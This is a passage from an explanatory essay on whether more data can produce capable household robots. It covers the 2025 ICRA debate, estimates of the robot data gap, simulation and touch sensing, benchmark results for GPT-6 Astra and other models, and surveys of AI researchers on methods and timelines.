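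## The dispute over whether robots can get enough of the right data

The scaling experiments suggest that a reliable household robot might need thousands or even millions of times more recordings than anyone has, and those recordings would have to contain what the robot needs to learn. In May 2025, roboticists debated this in Atlanta at the close of ICRA, their largest research conference, under the title "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?" Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments under the same title in *Science Robotics* that August.

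### The ICRA debate

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for "true". Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University (not the Park who proposed the butler test) argued for "false". According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), the speakers first defended assigned positions and then moved towards their own opinions, and all six favoured a mix of the two approaches.

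Tedrake had the best evidence for relying on data. His two-armed robot learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, as its demonstrations covered more tasks, it began to recover from its own mistakes, which engineers had previously programmed robots to do by hand. Rus argued that physical equations work well for simple, controlled tasks, but that nobody can write them for folding laundry. Garg thought that researchers who insist on a model before collecting data would end up in "analysis paralysis", because a complicated task has too many constraints to work out beforehand.

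Billard replied that robot data are scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so a recording helps only if it contains something new. She compared robots to students, who need good examples more than extra ones. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Frank Park pointed out that a robot that is right more than 99% of the time can still do serious harm in the remaining cases. He wanted engineers to build their existing knowledge of motion and force into robots.

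By "models", these speakers mostly meant equations and other structure that engineers supply, such as a formula for how an arm moves when its motors turn. If they are right, engineers should combine hand-written knowledge with learning. That wouldn't satisfy critics who think symbolic and learning-based AI make the same mistake. The two sides also overlap in practice. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* noted, in response to an audience question, that simulated training data come from a model.

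### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, moderated the debate. Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data he knew of covered about one year and had taken almost that long to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

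Goldberg refers to "commonly-accepted metrics" and a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, but doesn't list his inputs. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he describes the figure as the time it would take to read the text alone, which is easy to check. Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning*, give the training data of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, as 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Suppose there are 15 trillion, each token is worth three-quarters of a word, and an adult reads 238 words a minute:

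15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ words

1.1 × 10¹³ ÷ 238 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 90,000 years

The reader never sleeps, but Goldberg's order of magnitude is right.

Goldberg's figure for the rate of collection soon became outdated. Xiaomi's recordings alone cover about 11 years, and Generalist claims to have 57 years' worth. In AIhub's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026), Goldberg estimates that 10 to 100 years of robot data are available. By his figures, the gap shrank in about a year from a factor of 100,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000.

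Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. If people steered them all, the work would take about 880 million hours. At $20 an hour, wages would total about $18 billion, a large but not impossible sum for a large technology company.

The roboticist Chris Paxton made a more optimistic estimate in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He aimed for 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 2, and assumed that a robot records ten camera frames a second, each worth one token. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years. Paxton raised this to 70,000 years because much of what a robot records is useless. A thousand robots would take 70 years. He then assumed that each year of robot data could be supplemented with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video, and divided the 70 years by ten twice to get 0.7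 years.

The last step, dividing by 100, overstates the benefit of adding simulation and video. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years, not 100, so the thousand robots would need about 3.3 years. Dividing by 100 would be right only if simulation and video multiplied each other's value, and Paxton acknowledges that they may not combine so well. With Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens as the target, the thousand robots would need about 25 years, and 10,000 robots would need about two and a half.

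### Comparing reading with movement

All these estimates depend on how much an hour of robot data is worth, which nobody has measured. A person reads about 19,000 tokens an hour. Paxton's robot collects 36,000 an hour, or 3,600 if only a tenth of its time is useful. He notes that each camera image takes up hundreds of tokens, but discounts them because they are so repetitive. The table shows how much the estimates change with the value assumed for an hour of robot data.

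| What an hour of robot data is worth | Tokens per hour | Years of robot data equal to 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token per frame, with a tenth of the time useful | 3,600 | 475,000 |
| An hour of reading | 19,000 | 90,000 |
| One token per frame | 36,000 | 48,000 |
| A hundred tokens per frame | 3.6 million | 475 |

On the last assumption, Generalist already has about an eighth of the data it needs. The amount of raw data is a poor measure of what a robot can learn, because watching a kitchen for a month would not teach it to cook. By that measure, the gap would disappear. Scientific American quotes LeCun's claim that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. At that rate, a robot that took in as much data as a child would catch up with those models in about a month.

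Goldberg thinks robots probably need more data than language models. He argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there are vastly more possible motions than sentences, which typically draw on a vocabulary of about 20,000 words. But the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how many examples a learner needs. Moving a hand 10 centimetres usually has almost the same effect as moving it 10.1, so a network can fill in the cases between its examples. His argument is stronger where objects touch, because a difference of a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

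How much data a robot needs also depends on how it learns. Companies trained language models on far more text than a person needs to learn a language, so a robot with a better learning method might need far less than 100,000 years of data. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to predict when robots will have the data they need.

### Teleoperation and handheld grippers

Teleoperation produces accurate records of a robot's movements, but eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. According to Paxton, Physical Intelligence spent a year collecting about 10,000 hours for its first model.

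Cheaper equipment has helped. Paxton singles out two designs in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*. One is ALOHA, a set of arms for teaching robots two-handed tasks. A mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. The other is UMI, a handheld gripper like the ones Xiaomi used. Recordings made with UMI don't count as teleoperation because nobody steers a robot. That may be why Goldberg could still tell ICRA in June 2026 that the largest teleoperation dataset amounted to about a year of data, as Robohub's *Reflections from ICRA 2026* (2026) reports.

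These recordings leave out much of what a person feels. Holson complained in 2025 that teleoperators got no force feedback at the wrist and no sense of touch, and could do little with a robot's fingers except open and close them. He guessed from videos that the robots were accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. Someone using a handheld gripper can feel a drawer stick, but a camera on the gripper doesn't record the force.

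### Simulation

A simulator can produce years of practice in a day, and robots trained this way have learned to walk and do backflips. Goldberg considers simulation unreliable for teaching robots to handle objects, because slight errors in simulating friction or how a surface bends can make a robot drop things. For example, a simulated sponge may look real but spring back too quickly.

Adding some real data to simulated data helps. Paxton describes a 2025 experiment by Maddukuri and colleagues in which a humanoid learned from ten real demonstrations and a thousand simulated ones. He considers whether simulation could therefore cut the need for real data a hundredfold, but doubts that this would hold indefinitely. His doubt is justified, because the ratio of simulated to real demonstrations doesn't show how many real demonstrations the simulated ones replaced.

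Arriaga and colleagues object to using equations to generate millions of examples and then training a network to learn what the equations already contained. They would prefer robots to calculate with the equations directly. Direct calculation works well when an object's shape, weight and friction are known, but a household robot often lacks this information. Practice with thousands of simulated sponges might teach it to cope without measuring each one. Arriaga and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, and want robots to estimate their own uncertainty and extend their models as they encounter new things.

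In his 2026 talk, Goldberg also discussed world models, which can generate predicted video for robots to learn from. According to Robohub, he said they don't yet capture physics properly and sometimes invent things. A robot that practised in such a video could learn to expect a mug to pass through a table.

### Videos of people

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Even if all of it showed people doing chores, it would be only about a third of his target. The bigger problem is that two-dimensional video doesn't show exactly where the fingers are in three dimensions or how hard they press. Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to find a way to recover those exact finger positions from video in the foreseeable future.

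Companies can avoid some of the problems with YouTube videos by recording their own. Tesla's workers have worn helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding shirts and picking things up, and the American robot company Figure announced in 2025 that it would train its humanoids on first-person video. Handheld grippers also record the path of the hand, so nobody has to work it out from the video, and Xiaomi's results show that robots can learn from such recordings. But video of a person using all five fingers still has to be translated into movements for a robot with two.

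### Robots already at work

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots doing paid work. There were over four million industrial robots in 2023, according to Paxton, but most repeat the same task in the same place, so their recordings add little variety. A general-purpose robot would collect better data, but nobody can deploy one until it works.

Goldberg proposes to get round this with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses learning where it helps and standard calculations elsewhere. A neural network might choose where to grip a parcel. The robot would then use geometry to calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper there, and a planning program to find a path without collisions. If the robot fails, engineers can test each part separately. Once it is good enough to sell, they can use the data it records to improve it and help it learn related skills.

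His example is his own company, Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. MIT LIDS, an MIT laboratory that hosted one of his talks, gives the total as 200,000 hours, which works out at about 500 parcels an hour. The original system had trained on three-dimensional computer designs that did not include bags, which are hard to simulate because they change shape. It became good at picking up bags with suction cups after learning from data collected at work. This is an advantage over simulation, but data from sorting parcels contains very little about handling objects in a kitchen.

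In 2026 Goldberg proposed a faster way to build the first version, in which, according to ICRA's *Plenary Sessions*, language models would write programs that combine engineered and learned skills. He told AIhub that even putting groceries in a basket takes so much code that the models began to break one part while fixing another. His students so divided the program into steps, such as finding an object and planning a grasp, and gave each step to a separate AI agent. The resulting program has explicit steps, like Shakey's plans, but a neural network writes them. Goldberg still expects learned models to take over eventually.

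Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence is more optimistic about learning directly from deployed robots. On a podcast from A3, a trade association for automation companies, he said many researchers had been wrong to assume that collecting real-world data was an insurmountable obstacle. He now considers judgment harder than basic movement. For example, a robot that can wash dishes may fail to rewash a clean plate after dropping it on the floor.

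### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks objects to both the kind and the amount of data companies are recording. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he argues that a robot trained only on video will not become dexterous, because video leaves out touch.

He starts from three successes of end-to-end learning, in which a network learns every step from input to output. Speech recognition builds on methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve the parts of a sound that a listener needs. Image recognition uses cameras and preserves which points in a picture are next to each other. Language models use writing. In each case, people already had a way to record the information and send it to someone else who could understand it. They have no comparable method for touch, so nobody can record how a sleeve feels and play it back to another person's fingers.

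Brooks cites as evidence two films made in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about a thousand at the tip of each finger.

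But the woman did light the match, so the film shows that touch makes delicate work much easier, not that such work is impossible without it. She could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand and arm, and she had spent her life handling things with working fingertips. Similarly, surgeons have stitched tissue through da Vinci robots since around 2000, and for most of that time the robots gave them almost no sense of touch. They too had first learned to use their hands normally, so neither example shows that a beginner could learn from sight alone.

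Experiments with robots provide some evidence that vision can replace touch. Physical Intelligence's robot learned Holson's chores using only camera images and the positions of its joints, and these chores included using a key, which might seem to require touch. In the peg experiments by Xu and colleagues, adding a wrist camera also made a tighter fit possible. Vision can replace touch when a robot can see a key jam or cloth stretch, but it is less likely to help when the hand hides the object or a glass starts to slip by a fraction of a millimetre.

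Other researchers have accepted Brooks's point and started recording touch. Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, whose sensors record what they touch, and the wearer feels some of the resistance at the joints. Rus's group records fingertip pressure while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. At ICRA 2026, the Chinese company TARS showed a hand that it claims can detect by touch whether something is slippery, rough or hard. Robohub's reporter also saw the company's humanoid zip up a backpack, which few of the robots on show could have done.

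If touch turns out to be essential for many chores, companies will have to record those chores again with better sensors, and today's totals will overstate how much useful data they have. Researchers could test this fairly by training two copies of a robot on the same demonstrations, one with the touch readings and one without, and comparing them on a wide range of chores.

Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most systems learn to choose an action from current sensor readings, but he suspects that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. A woman looking for her keys in a bag, for instance, knows what she wants to find and changes her grip based on what she feels. This is a reasonable criticism of simple imitation, but engineers can build planning into learning systems, as RoboJEPA shows.

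### Missing data and insufficient data

Goldberg and Brooks both expect useful humanoids to take longer than their makers promise. But a robot that lacks data, or the right kind of data, doesn't necessarily need a new framework of intelligence. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and better sensors and recordings could resolve Brooks's complaint about touch.

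Arriaga and colleagues go further and argue that more data will improve robots but won't make them fully autonomous. They point out that a robot must cope with many combinations of tasks, places and people. A thousand chores in a thousand homes with a hundred people would make 100 million combinations. If a robot needed separate demonstrations for each, nobody could record enough.

However, robots already manage some combinations they haven't seen. Lin and colleagues' bottle robot did so in new places, and Xiaomi's model did so less reliably in simulated kitchens. So the data needed should grow more slowly than the number of combinations. Even if Arriaga and colleagues are right, their proposal to add physics, probability and explicit programs to neural networks would be a different design for computational AI, not a replacement for it.

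Deutsch does think a new framework is needed, because he denies that generalising from data can produce new explanations, however much data there is. One way to look for evidence of this is to have a person steer a robot through an unfamiliar chore, using only the robot's cameras and other sensors. If the person can do the chore this way and the robot can't do it alone, the hardware isn't the problem. *The sample efficiency black hole*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports that people can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks by themselves.

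That comparison suggests that the robots learn inefficiently, but it doesn't show why. They might catch up with more varied data or a better learning algorithm. Deutsch's case would be stronger if robots with good sensors kept failing at new chores as their training data became larger and more varied. So far, Xiaomi's own tests on new chores are weak evidence against this pattern.

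## How robots perform in tests and at work

Xiaomi chose the chores for its own test and judged the results, as most robot companies do. Some research groups now run tests in which entrants don't choose the chores or judge the results. In the best-known test of household chores, robots succeeded in 12% of attempts in 2025 and 48% in 2026.

### The BEHAVIOR challenge

In 2026, the BEHAVIOR challenge had 100 chores in simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, for a wheeled robot with two arms and three cameras. Entrants could train on 200 recordings of each chore, made by people steering the same simulated robot. The recordings average about six minutes, and a robot gets one and a half times as long as the people took to do the chore.

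A program then checks which of the goal's conditions the robot has met. The Q-score is the fraction met, so a robot that meets three of four conditions gets 0.75, but it completes the chore only if it meets all four. The organisers rank the leading teams on 20 arrangements of each chore that the entrants have not seen.

The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had a Q-score of 0.26 and completed 12.4% of attempts, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 winner, The North Star, had a Q-score of 0.68 and completed 48.2%, according to the official results given in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that came second. A Huawei team also called The North Star completed 7.6% in 2025. Easier new chores don't explain the improvement, because He and colleagues measured a 38% success rate for their robot on the 50 chores from 2025, three times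 the previous year's best, even though it had less time.

Longer training explains part of the gain. The 2025 winners concluded that their first network needed more training, so they put most of their effort into that for their next entry, described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026). The Q-score on the old chores rose from 0.26 to 0.37. They also fixed bugs and added recordings of 50 more chores, so the extra training may not explain the whole gain.

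He and colleagues also changed the design. Their network predicts future video along with the robot's movements, which is close to what Hawkins wanted. On its own, the network completed 21% of attempts. They then trained small add-ons for groups of chores and for picking, placing, opening and closing. They also trained a separate program to estimate the robot's progress. These and other adjustments raised the success rate to 41%. All the parts learn from data, but engineers decided how to divide the work among them.

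Such a robot seems able to do most of the chores some of the time. He and colleagues counted every test situation that any version of their system had completed, and these made up 79.5% of the total. Few of the situations were therefore impossible. But the figure isn't evidence that the right settings would produce a much better robot, because three independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, would give about the same result.

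Small failure rates also compound over long chores. If a chore has ten steps and a robot succeeds at each 93% of the time, it will finish only 48% of its attempts. To finish 99%, it would have to succeed at each step 99.9% of the time.

Results from the official test are better evidence than those from entrants' own tests. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports that its system completed 45% of attempts on the public version of the test. Anyverse's official entry, which used the same method, completed 32%. The paper may describe a later version of the system. The official test, which is hidden, is not simply harder, since He and colleagues got almost identical results on both tests.

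Even the official score doesn't measure whether a robot can learn a new chore, because entrants have 200 recordings of every chore in the test. A robot can also meet a task's conditions despite making obvious mistakes. In the bacon-cooking task, it doesn't have to turn off the stove, and bacon still counts as cooked after it has burned.

### Independent tests on real robots

Testing real robots fairly is harder, because a company can pick a kitchen that suits its robot. *RoboArena* (2025) deals with this by letting testers choose their own tasks and rooms. They run two robot models one after the other, without knowing which is which, and say which did better. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), testers at seven universities made 612 such comparisons, which produced a ranking closer to that of a much more exhaustive test than testing at one fixed site would have. However, all the tests used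 the same type of arm, and a ranking doesn't show how far even the best model is from matching a person.

RoboChallenge measures how often models succeed at 30 tabletop tasks using real robot arms. In January 2026 the leading model, Spirit v1.5 from the Chinese company Spirit AI, succeeded in about half its attempts.

In Butter-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a language model steers a robot vacuum cleaner around an office to deliver butter. The model must find the right package, notice if the person who asked for it has moved, and wait until they have taken it. The robot has no hands, so a clumsy grip can't explain its failures. In October 2025, the best model scored 40% and people averaged 95%. Almost a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has done much better than earlier language models at controlling robots.

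### A general-purpose model in control

Astra takes in text and images and was not built for robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 models trained specifically for robots. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% with the same software, so improvements in a general-purpose model carried over to robots.

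The averages hide large differences:

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |

On a task that involved solving an equation, Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts, while no robot model succeeded at all. But Astra built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best robot model. In one attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it, but not the robot models, a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

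Astra does far better with examples and more time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports an 81.9% success rate on RoboDojo when Astra could study the demonstrations beforehand, write notes and small programs for itself, and make up to ten times the usual number of movements. The extra movements alone roughly tripled the success rate, because Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried another way.

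But the simulation was paused while Astra computed, which took an average of 55 minutes per attempt. RoboDojo's normal limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement.

A trained robot model can supply some of the missing skill. On RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded in 7% of attempts. The success rate rose to 26% when Astra checked and corrected π0.5's proposed movements, and to 54% when Astra had also studied demonstrations. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements and Astra the rest.

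Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for 14 BEHAVIOR chores that their own trained network did badly. Before the test, Astra practised each chore in the simulator. It tried one part at a time, restored the scene after a failure, compared its movements with a person's and wrote down what worked. Its connection strengths did not change. Over the last two days of practice, it succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts at a chore in a new layout. Its average Q-score in the test was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for the trained network. The team had picked chores where Astra looked likely to help, so it might not do as well on the other 86. Each attempt cost tens of dollars and took about 17 times as long as the same movements would in real life.

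### Astra on real robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports tests on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations this time. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the results.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one type of arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way and searching | 9 of 23 |
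| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the first and last rows. When Astra drops a block, the block stays on the table and Astra can pick it up again. On one robot arm, however, two of three attempts to insert a plug ended when a joint fault stopped the robot. Retrying was also much slower on the humanoid, where a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour, about 90% of which Astra spent computing.

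### Moving a model to a new robot

People still had to prepare each of the eight robots that used the same model. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp something. After researchers wrote scripts for closing the fingers, it succeeded three times out of three.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, August 2026), a survey from the Japanese research institute AIST, covers models, data and other knowledge that engineers reuse on different robots. It calls the work that remains after such reuse the embodiment gap. Suppose a network has learned to wipe a table with one arm, and engineers install it on another. The command "move slightly forward" may now make the arm press harder, because the new arm has a different gripper and its motors respond differently. The network still recognises the table and the cloth, but someone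 has to adjust the movement.

Three researchers sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the main work each leaves on a new robot:

- connecting a plan to skills that the robot already has
- matching the model's commands to the robot's controls
- managing contact and force
- stopping safely and recovering after a failure

Domae and colleagues placed none of the 21 systems under safety and recovery, and they conclude that recovery has not yet become a central aim of research on these models. This sorting can't measure how much work recovery would take, because each system got only one category and most still had an earlier problem to solve. The categories are also hard to apply, since all three researchers initially agreed on the remaining work for only 10 of the 21.

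The survey's advice on reporting is more useful than its map. Domae and colleagues want researchers to report the human work a robot needed along with its success rate. Two robots may both succeed in 90% of attempts, but one might have needed weeks of new recordings, repeated camera adjustments and a person to stop it whenever it went wrong.

### Robots at work

Companies that put robots to work mostly report how much the robots have done. In November 2025, Figure said its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours at BMW's factory in South Carolina, or about 72 an hour. The company's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly without human intervention, but even at 99% the robots would have failed on about 900.

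Fortune reported in April 2025 that BMW said only one Figure robot worked at its factory at a time, although Figure's chief executive had described a fleet there. Fortune also reported that the robot had practised outside production hours until shortly before then.

Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its two-legged robot Digit had moved over 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. Few robots with legs had done as much real work. But both jobs consist of the same few movements in a place the company has prepared, so they are closer to traditional factory automation than to Park's butler.

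Homes are less predictable, and people have steered robots through much of the work there. When 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid Neo in October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent time with one. A person controlled it remotely for every chore she saw, and it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. 1X said Neo would do more by itself by the time customers received it, and that company staff could steer it through chores it couldn't do alone. Tesla staff also helped control the humanoids that served drinks at a company event in October 2024.

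These demonstrations are therefore poor evidence of what the robots can do alone. Counts of parts or crates are also weak evidence, because they don't show how often a person intervened.

### Progress without a body

Astra also takes tests that need no body, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that resemble video games. A player has to explore, plan and sometimes work out the goal, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). The organisers keep some games hidden so nobody can train a model on them. People can solve all the games.

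When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. These tests all used the same standard software to connect the model to the game. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, so only its 62.7% score can be compared with the other models' scores. The score also depends on how few moves a player needs, so 62.7% is not the share of games that Astra finished.

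This is strong evidence against the claim that learning systems can only repeat what their training contained. A player that had only stored moves from other games would not know what the buttons do in a new one, or what counts as winning. Astra had to experiment and use the results, which resembles the conjecture and criticism that Deutsch considers essential. He could reply that people designed these games to be solvable in a short time, whereas nobody knows in advance what would explain dark matter, but a robot butler doesn't need to make that kind of discovery.

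The games are easier than a kitchen because nothing changes until the player moves, every button press has an exact effect, and losing wastes only some moves. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes Astra controlling a robot in a simulated flat that kept changing while Astra decided what to do. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, when the egg had already charred. On another occasion, Astra put milk in the fridge, started carrying fruit to the table and left the fridge open for almost eight minutes.

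Astra also had trouble with an unfamiliar kind of tap. It kept pushing the handle instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. This failure is harder to reconcile with its success at unfamiliar games, because figuring out how a tap works is similar to figuring out how a game works.

### Reasons for the gap

Hardware can't explain the failures in BEHAVIOR, because people completed every chore with the same simulated robot, although they may have had a better view than its cameras gave. On real robots, hardware has caused problems. An overheated motor ended both of one robot's attempts to collect flowers, and another robot's finger joints stalled during repeated grasps.

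Missing data explains some of the pattern on RoboDojo. Robot models beat Astra at precise tasks they had demonstrations for, and did very badly at the open-ended tasks, which had none. When Astra studied demonstrations for a set of simulated humanoid tasks, its success rate rose from 71% to 91%. But the notes it took helped less the more the tests differed from the demonstrated tasks, so companies would need many more demonstrations or a model that learns more from each one.

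Poor recovery from mistakes also makes robots unreliable, but existing methods can teach some kinds of recovery. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a coffee-making robot that often failed to recover after fumbling the filter. Adding a small network that factored in what the robot had just done raised its success after a failure from 14% to 94% at one step and from 8% to 82% at another. The researchers tested their own robot, and only on mistakes they had chosen, but each figure comes from 100 attempts.

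The tap and fridge episodes are the best evidence here that an idea might be missing. Astra seemed to attend to the object in the robot's hand and lose track of the rest of the room, and it repeated a movement that had already failed. Hawkins and Deutsch would expect this from a system that doesn't predict the results of its actions or look for explanations. But these were a few selected episodes with one model.

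Astra has also solved problems of this kind. When a robot's gripper blocked its view of a vase, Astra moved the other arm to point its wrist camera at the opening, then put the flower in. People rarely demonstrate this, because they can usually see the vase themselves. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour, but they had advised Astra to use an idle camera this way, so their example is weaker evidence of what it can work out alone.

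For now, slowness and unreliability explain more of the failures than a missing idea does, because Astra succeeds much more often when its surroundings stay still while it computes and it can try again. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the tests in the simulated flat and pausing the simulation whenever Astra is computing, in which case the egg should survive. If Astra still pushed the tap handle until the sink overflowed, and later models with more training did the same, critics who think something is missing would have a much stronger case.

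## Surveys and forecasts, and how the dispute changes a date

AI researchers have answered several surveys since 2012 about which methods will produce human-level machines and when. In the recent ones, most researchers doubt that present methods are enough, yet some of the doubters expect human-level AI within a few years. They can believe both if they think someone will soon find what is missing. A forecast therefore depends on both whether scaling works and how soon researchers develop new ideas.

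### What researchers say about method

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited researchers in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The survey asked which approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several approaches and chose nearly five on average.

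| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms revealed by neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods now completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

About 60% of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey left neural networks out of the approaches they chose. Neural networks have since produced most of the field's progress, so experts' opinions about method are unreliable. Müller and Bostrom also checked whether people who considered certain approaches crucial, such as embodied systems, expected a longer wait, and found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. But the question doesn't separate supporters of scaling from critics, because someone who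 chose both neural networks and unknown methods might have thought that either would be enough or that both were essential.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US scientific society, asked the question more directly in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun, who says scaling language models won't be enough, though the question covered all current approaches. Two thirds of the 475 people surveyed worked at universities. As AAAI (2025) points out, universities don't develop the leading models, so these respondents may have seen less of what scaling can do than company researchers have,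 and they also have less money at stake.

Someone can doubt that scaling is enough without wanting a new framework of intelligence. More than 60% of respondents thought that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. This would combine two existing branches of AI, which critics say share a mistake. Of those who answered the questions on embodiment, 75% agreed that it was important for the future of AI research, but only 31% of respondents chose that topic. According to AAAI's chapter on embodiment, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots that perform at human level, and researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

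In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Of the researchers, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. The difference between 76% and 52% doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds, because the two polls had different questions and respondents. For instance, someone might expect scaling alone to fail but a series of ordinary improvements to succeed.

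The dates in the Cybernews poll are surprisingly early. About 22% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. Together, these groups made up 68 of the 103 respondents. Since 54 respondents said AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 19 must have given both answers. A few may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough, but the others must expect the breakthrough within five years.

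### What each date would require of a robot

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about two milestones. It defines the first, high-level machine intelligence, as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines the second, full automation of labour, as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

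Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, so it would be unwise to treat the latest date as settled. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and those at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

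Taken literally, "every task" includes plumbing and bathing a baby. Machines that met this definition would have to do chores better and more cheaply than professionals, which is more than a human-level robot needs to do. But different machines could do different tasks, so no single robot would need to learn whatever an adult can.

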